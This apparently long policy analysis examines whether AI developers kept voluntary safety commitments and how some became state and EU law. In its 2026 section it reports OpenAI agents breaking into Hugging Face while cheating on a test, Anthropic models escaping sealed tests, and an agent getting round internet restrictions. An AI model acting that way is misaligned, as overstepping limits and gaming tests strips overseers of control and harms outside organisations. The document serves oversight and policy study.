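The framework is still voluntary for most private companies. Liu argues that it spread to them through government contracts and became a default standard because federal audits and budgets were built around it. That is plausible, but Liu gives no figures for how many companies adopted it for this reason or how many breaches it prevented. Companies may also have adopted it because they found it useful or because their competitors had.

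Ohio, Utah, Connecticut and Iowa added a different kind of incentive by giving companies that suffer a data breach a defence in court if their security followed a recognised standard such as the NIST framework. A company that ignores the framework breaks no law but gives up that defence. This let the states encourage companies to follow a standard without inspecting them, although the defence is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be sued.

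### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

In February 2012 the Obama administration also published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which set out seven principles for how companies should treat personal data. It had no legal force of its own. Companies, campaigners and other interested groups were to turn the principles into detailed codes of conduct, and Obama said he wanted Congress to write the principles into law.

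The administration published a draft bill in 2015 that would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the principles. Companies objected that the rules would hold back innovation. Privacy groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Watchdog, thought the draft was full of loopholes and disliked that it would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress agreed to sponsor it, so it was never introduced.

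Liu attributes the different outcomes mainly to who was supposed to comply. The White House could review a federal agency's budget and order it to follow a cybersecurity framework. It had no comparable power over Facebook or Google, which did not depend on the government for sales or funding. It could still have used its purchases to influence smaller companies that sold it software, but firms that earned their money from advertising held most of the personal data that worried people.

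The FTC's one existing power was to act against a company that publicly adopted a privacy code and then broke it, because that would deceive consumers. This made privacy promises partly enforceable, but it also gave cautious companies a reason not to make them, since a company that said little about privacy was harder to accuse of deception.

Californians could also put pressure on legislators by proposing laws for a state-wide vote. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on the ballot. Companies disliked the measure and knew that a law made by voters would be very hard to amend. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June, within days of the deadline, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure in return. The act gave Californians enforceable rights to see their data, delete it and stop companies from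 selling it, which six years of federal principles had not done.

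## Have AI developers kept their safety promises?

The White House had little direct power over Facebook and Google in 2012 or over AI developers in 2023, and both times it asked for promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included searching models for dangerous behaviour before release (red-teaming), guarding model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and publishing what the models could and could not do. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

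### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

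The researchers counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore means they found no adequate public proof, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company can have good reasons to keep its defences secret.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53.3% |
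| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association (6) | 74.4% |
| Non-members (10) | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 (7) | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 (8) | 44.6% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The two comparisons between groups are nearly the same, because the forum's six members were all among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, no better than most of the companies that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The scores can't show whether signing changed what companies did, because there are no scores for companies that didn't sign.

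Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, because the first figure gives Palantir no marks and the second gives it full marks. Both figures are low, but secrecy is also easiest to defend in this area. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2 per cent, though half of them passed much of that test automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images.

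Vague wording in the commitments made some of the other scores generous. One commitment included "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the same government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

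### From a dangerous capability to a halt

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish and follow frontier safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger particular safeguards. Anthropic had published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2025) described as "a living document". Google published a framework just before the summit.

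Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published their safety frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, as Wildeford reported at the time. Elon Musk's company xAI produced a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months later. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's review for the campaign group the Midas Project, deals mostly with these late and disputed cases. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. That report found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outside checks on compliance were limited.

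Each framework is based on conditional, or "if-then", promises. In Anthropic's policy, one dangerous capability was giving novices useful help in making biological weapons. The company tests new models for this ability, for instance by measuring how much they help with the necessary steps. If a model has the ability, or testers can't rule it out, Anthropic must apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Under the original policy, if those protections weren't ready, the company had to hold the model back and, if necessary, pause training.

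Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The promise worked as intended, but the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic never had to carry out its commitment to halt if they weren't.

Anthropic did drop a related promise. In 2023 it promised that, before reaching ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and the warning signs that a model was approaching it. By May 2025 its policy described capabilities that would require ASL-4 but no longer included the detailed warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the deletion in a marked-up copy of the policy but left it out of its main list of changes.

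### Promises that the companies rewrote

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened a promise that could have stopped them from selling or building something.

| Company and date | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no list of forbidden uses |
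| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model whose risk remains above "medium" after safeguards | Safeguards before release, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No unconditional duty to pause |

Google made its promise in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When it withdrew the promise, Google cited competition and a complicated geopolitical situation, and its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development. Wildeford accepts that the change may have been justified, but he sees a habit of making bold promises under public scrutiny and quietly dropping them when business interests shift. Google had already taken on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, in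 2021. The promise had closed off a growing market to Google, regardless of how careful its rivals were about safety.

Before OpenAI can use its clause to adjust its safeguards, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard on one model protects the public less once an equally dangerous model is available without it.

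In game-theoretic terms, OpenAI promises to cooperate until another developer defects, which could discourage rivals from defecting. But a single defection is enough to release OpenAI from its promise. If eight developers each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping comparable safeguards for a year, and they decide independently, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one won't. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

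Anthropic's change was the most important, because its pause pledge was the strongest of these promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

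Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model was dangerous could have stopped Anthropic's work, so everyone involved had a motive to conclude that it wasn't. Karnofsky didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

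Gallagher replies that the old requirements were sound and failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for enormous training runs won't accept rules that limit their returns. Another solution to Karnofsky's problem is to have someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. That would remove the conflict of interest and keep the pause, but leave Anthropic at the same disadvantage against its rivals.

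Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate, legally required frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Gallagher complains that Anthropic's framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy.

### Disputes about whether a company broke its rules

In August 2025 xAI made an unusually exact commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that dishonesty could be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

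In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics understood OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to require safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that developers did not intend) in any model with that rating. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, which it admitted it had no reliable way to test. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler found the wording unambiguous, but no independent body existed to settle the dispute.

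Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old tests still applied, and later said it had done some further testing. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model, which is plausible, though only Google could confirm it.

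### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had escaped from tests that were meant to be sealed and entered other organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Both companies stopped some of their work in response.

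OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in some of the training that prepares models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*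 (2026). By 19 November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

Most of these stops followed an accident, so they don't show that companies will stop when a test first warns of danger. OpenAI came closer to this on 7 August, when it said it could not rule out that the first GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). That is roughly how a frontier safety framework is supposed to work, although OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the break-in at Hugging Face.

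Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model is the strongest evidence that a developer will accept a delay before something goes wrong. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had put off the model's main training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also put new frontier releases on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October, so Anthropic wasn't simply matching a slowdown elsewhere.

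Anthropic therefore slowed down nine months after giving up its promise to do so. The company can choose when to resume, and outsiders can't confirm when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei has asked Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Under the earlier tests for telling forestalling from preparation, his request for a stricter rule that also binds competitors suggests preparation. Such a rule would also put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than waiting alone.

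### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei also offered to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could see how a company trains a model and question the people responsible, whereas outside testers usually see only a nearly finished product.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to carry out its offer by giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.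 Anthropic can't veto their findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

The other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

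METR's reports from that autumn show how much the terms matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped others to go faster. He also said that this assessment had begun earlier and was separate from the September offer.

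METR did publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind, since Anthropic had previously said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

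OpenAI has not matched the offer. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
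|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A few models, selected safety tests and records |
| Publication | No veto on findings about risk; narrow redactions | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

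The pilots still have some value. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and Apollo has the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

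Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR is to examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, but that OpenAI acknowledged the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed. According to a critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages to one another. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators before it fired him, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon.

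OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It presented the programme as support for the White House accord it had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme may well satisfy the accord but falls short of Altman's stronger promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI could still come closer to keeping that promise.

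### Competition, vague wording or lack of verification?

Vague wording explains the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex and some of the generous scores for the White House commitments. It doesn't explain why xAI released a model far above a numerical limit, or why Anthropic reversed its old pause pledge, which was clear enough to be burdensome. More precise wording would have made breaches easier to recognise, but a company could still have rewritten the promise.

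Without verification, outsiders can't determine which model Deep Think was running on or how well most companies protect their weights. The lack of verification matters less for the reversals, because Google and Anthropic changed their policies openly.

Competition is the explanation that best fits the reversals, and the one the companies themselves stress. It is also convenient for them, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise was too expensive to keep. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum include the industry's fiercest competitors, yet they scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, though most of their points required only documents or modest programmes. Keeping the promises that companies weakened could have delayed a product or shut them out of a market, and OpenAI's narrower access for evaluators protects secrets that rivals would like to have.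 Competition seems to weaken mainly the promises that are a heavy burden to keep.

Even then, it doesn't always prevail. After the break-in at Hugging Face, carrying on as before also became risky, with public alarm and, by November, a lawsuit from California. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, such an incident reduces the gain from defecting, though the effect may fade as attention moves elsewhere.

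Poor verification also makes competition worse. OpenAI can't tell whether Anthropic delayed its training run, and Anthropic can't tell how much work OpenAI stopped during OpenAI's pauses. A developer that can't see whether its rivals are holding back has to plan as if they aren't. Evaluators inside each company could confirm that a pause was real without revealing how the models work, which would give the other developers more reason to pause too.

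## Which AI promises have become law?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened a promise by publishing a new version of it. By late 2026, they could no longer do this with some promises, because three US states and the European Union had made them legal duties. The state laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| Promise | Law | Duty | Maximum penalty | What was lost |
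|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53 (from 2026), RAISE (2027), SB 315 (2028) | Publish a framework and comply with it | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million | Any minimum standard of safety |
| Share information about dangers | The same three laws | Report serious incidents within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
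| Let outsiders check | SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Any judgement of whether a model is safe to release |
| Label AI-generated content | EU AI Act; California's SB 942 | Mark output so that software can recognise it | EU: €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher. California: $5,000 per violation, counted daily | AI-generated text, in California |
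| Halt at a danger threshold | None of the three state laws; the EU AI Act in part | No automatic halt, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | EU: as above | The bans on release in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act |

### California's second attempt

SB 53 replaced a much stronger bill, SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor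 Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, would pass 10^26 calculations in under 12 days.

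The text of SB 53 contains unusually direct evidence that a voluntary practice shaped the law. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some were not reporting enough to protect the public (the text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*). New York's legislators adopted almost the same finding. Both states took a practice that some companies had started and required it of all large ones. But California's legislature had passed SB 1047 less than a year after Anthropic published the first framework, so it would probably have passed some law without the companies' example.

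SB 53 got weaker as it moved through the California legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' objections. They removed a requirement that developers hire independent auditors starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also made developers' assessments of the risks from models they use internally confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. Two trade groups opposed it outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

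### New York and Illinois build on the same text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California acted. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

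The amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in March 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, copies most of SB 53. It drops the original act's ban on dangerous releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

In a few places New York still went further than California. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise developers and can write further rules. A large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.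 The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer doesn't need the office's approval for the model, so this is not a licensing requirement.

Illinois restored the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that the delay gives auditors time to develop the expertise they need. The fines, listed in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, are the same as New York's.

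Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act's definitions don't specify what counts as a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture's business ties with Anthropic would rule out Faculty as Anthropic's auditor. The developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

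Under the Illinois act, an auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. If the framework allows the release of a risky model, the company can release one and the audit may still find no violations. Responsible Care's audits were similarly undemanding and had no measurable effect on chemical pollution. The Illinois audit is somewhat stronger because it can reveal that a company broke a specific promise, and the attorney general can then sue.

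California returned to the subject in 2026 with two laws about auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency that would also take complaints about them. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies to certify developers, who would then have had some protection in lawsuits. Neither early version required developers to hire an auditor. The laws could still help Illinois, whose audits will depend on having enough competent auditors by 2028.

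### Which incidents a company has to report

The California, New York and Illinois laws all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days after the developer discovers it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has happened. The 72-hour limit is in the Illinois act, although CSIS lists 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours in all three states. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but in California and New York the fines apply only to those above it.

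The deadlines are tight, but the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

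OpenAI's agents did not injure anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if it fell into that last category, which leaves much room for argument. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would have no duty to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful then.

### A legal duty to follow one's own policy

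Unusually, the central duty in these laws is for a company to comply with a framework that it writes and publishes itself. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework or makes a misleading statement about its compliance, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. Private citizens can't sue over a broken framework under the New York act, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fine.

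In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody had the authority to decide what OpenAI's policy required. Under SB 53, a court can now interpret a legally required framework. But the state doesn't set a minimum for what the framework must promise, so a cautious company could cover the ten required subjects in vague terms.

Suppose outside testers need another month before a release, and the delay would cost the developer $20 million in sales. If its framework promises to wait for them, the developer can release the model on time anyway and pay at most $1 million for that violation. It would pay nothing if the framework promised only to "consider" outside testing. The fine is too small to make the company keep an expensive promise, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the promise out of the framework. US privacy law gave companies a similar reason to promise little.

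Larger fines alone wouldn't solve this, because they would make companies keep more of their promises but also give them a stronger reason to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, preferred the first RAISE Act because it would have required reasonable safeguards whatever a company's policy contained. The group also wants agencies to be able to turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards. These standards would limit how far a company could lower its promises, but officials would have to keep them up to date.

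Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to address the new duties. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describe how the companies meet the law, while the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework remain voluntary. A reasonable argument for this separation is that companies would publish fewer experimental ideas if every one became enforceable on publication. But the policy the public knows best may not be the one a court would enforce. Anthropic's pause pledge, for example, was in its voluntary policy, and the company gave it up in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

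The law can still apply to the voluntary documents. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that rule covers more than the official framework. A company that claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it knew it wasn't could be breaking the rule. An attorney general might also argue that a voluntary policy counts as a framework under the act, which broadly defines one as any documented set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

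### A voluntary code attached to a binding act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. According to CSIS's summary, it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the Commission can also designate smaller models.

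These duties are binding but vague, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it meets the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but it can leave a company without proof that it obeyed the law. Signatories in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

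The code gives companies less freedom than SB 53 to choose an easy standard. Its signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these systems comes to the old promise to halt, although the company still makes the first judgement. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. CSIS reports that companies thought this requirement went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting on technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

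The duties on these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Fines are a poor measure of whether the Commission has used these powers. It can start with a private discussion or a request for documents, and it must let the company respond to its findings before imposing a fine. A contested case would be unlikely to finish in the first four months.

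### The Omnibus delay

While the Commission was gaining these powers, the EU was postponing the same Act's rules on "high-risk" AI through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The start date for systems that help decide, for instance, who gets a job, a loan or a university place moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

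This is a partial reversal. The rules are still law and have a new date, but people who apply for jobs or loans have to wait another 16 months for protections that the EU had already enacted. The Commission had a fair reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. But companies now have less reason to prepare on time, because they may expect another postponement. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter by adding bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from December 2026.

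Legal status made the reversal slower and more public. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to it, which took eight months. Google, by contrast, removed its promise about weapons by editing a web page.

### Did only the weaker bills pass?

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals "failed to gain traction", while modest ones that matched what companies were already doing became law. The history of individual clauses largely supports this. The shutdown requirement disappeared after SB 1047, and California and New York both dropped mandatory audits and any ban on dangerous releases.

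But the evidence is limited. Of the six state bills that CSIS compares, three became law, two were still pending, and only SB 1047 had failed. The three laws share most of their wording, so they are closer to one success than three. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also had enough support among legislators to pass, but one governor vetoed SB 1047 and another softened the RAISE Act.

Illinois's SB 315 doesn't fit the pattern well either. It passed with broad support from both parties, although no leading developer was yet undergoing the kind of yearly independent audit it requires. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill. Companies' willingness to accept a rule may therefore predict a bill's success better than their current practice does.

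HB 286, a Utah bill from outside the CSIS sample by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It would have required developers to report incidents within 15 days and large developers to also publish a safety plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes two additions, a child-protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

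HB 286 mirrored industry practice but failed to pass, which suggests that mirroring isn't enough. Its additions to that practice may have cost it some votes, but the White House called the whole bill unfixable and didn't ask for particular clauses to be removed. Fiefia's voters don't seem to have minded the bill, since in June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. The case isn't good evidence that companies forestall laws by offering promises instead, because the only known pressure came from the federal government, which opposed state regulation.

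The evidence favours the view that the voluntary practice of publishing frameworks hardened into law. Legislators cited the practice as their model, and Anthropic published draft principles for a law and supported a bill that would bind its competitors. Under the earlier tests, this looks more like preparing for a law than forestalling one. The trade groups' opposition to SB 53 is evidence against this, but it isn't clear that they spoke for the companies that had made the promises.

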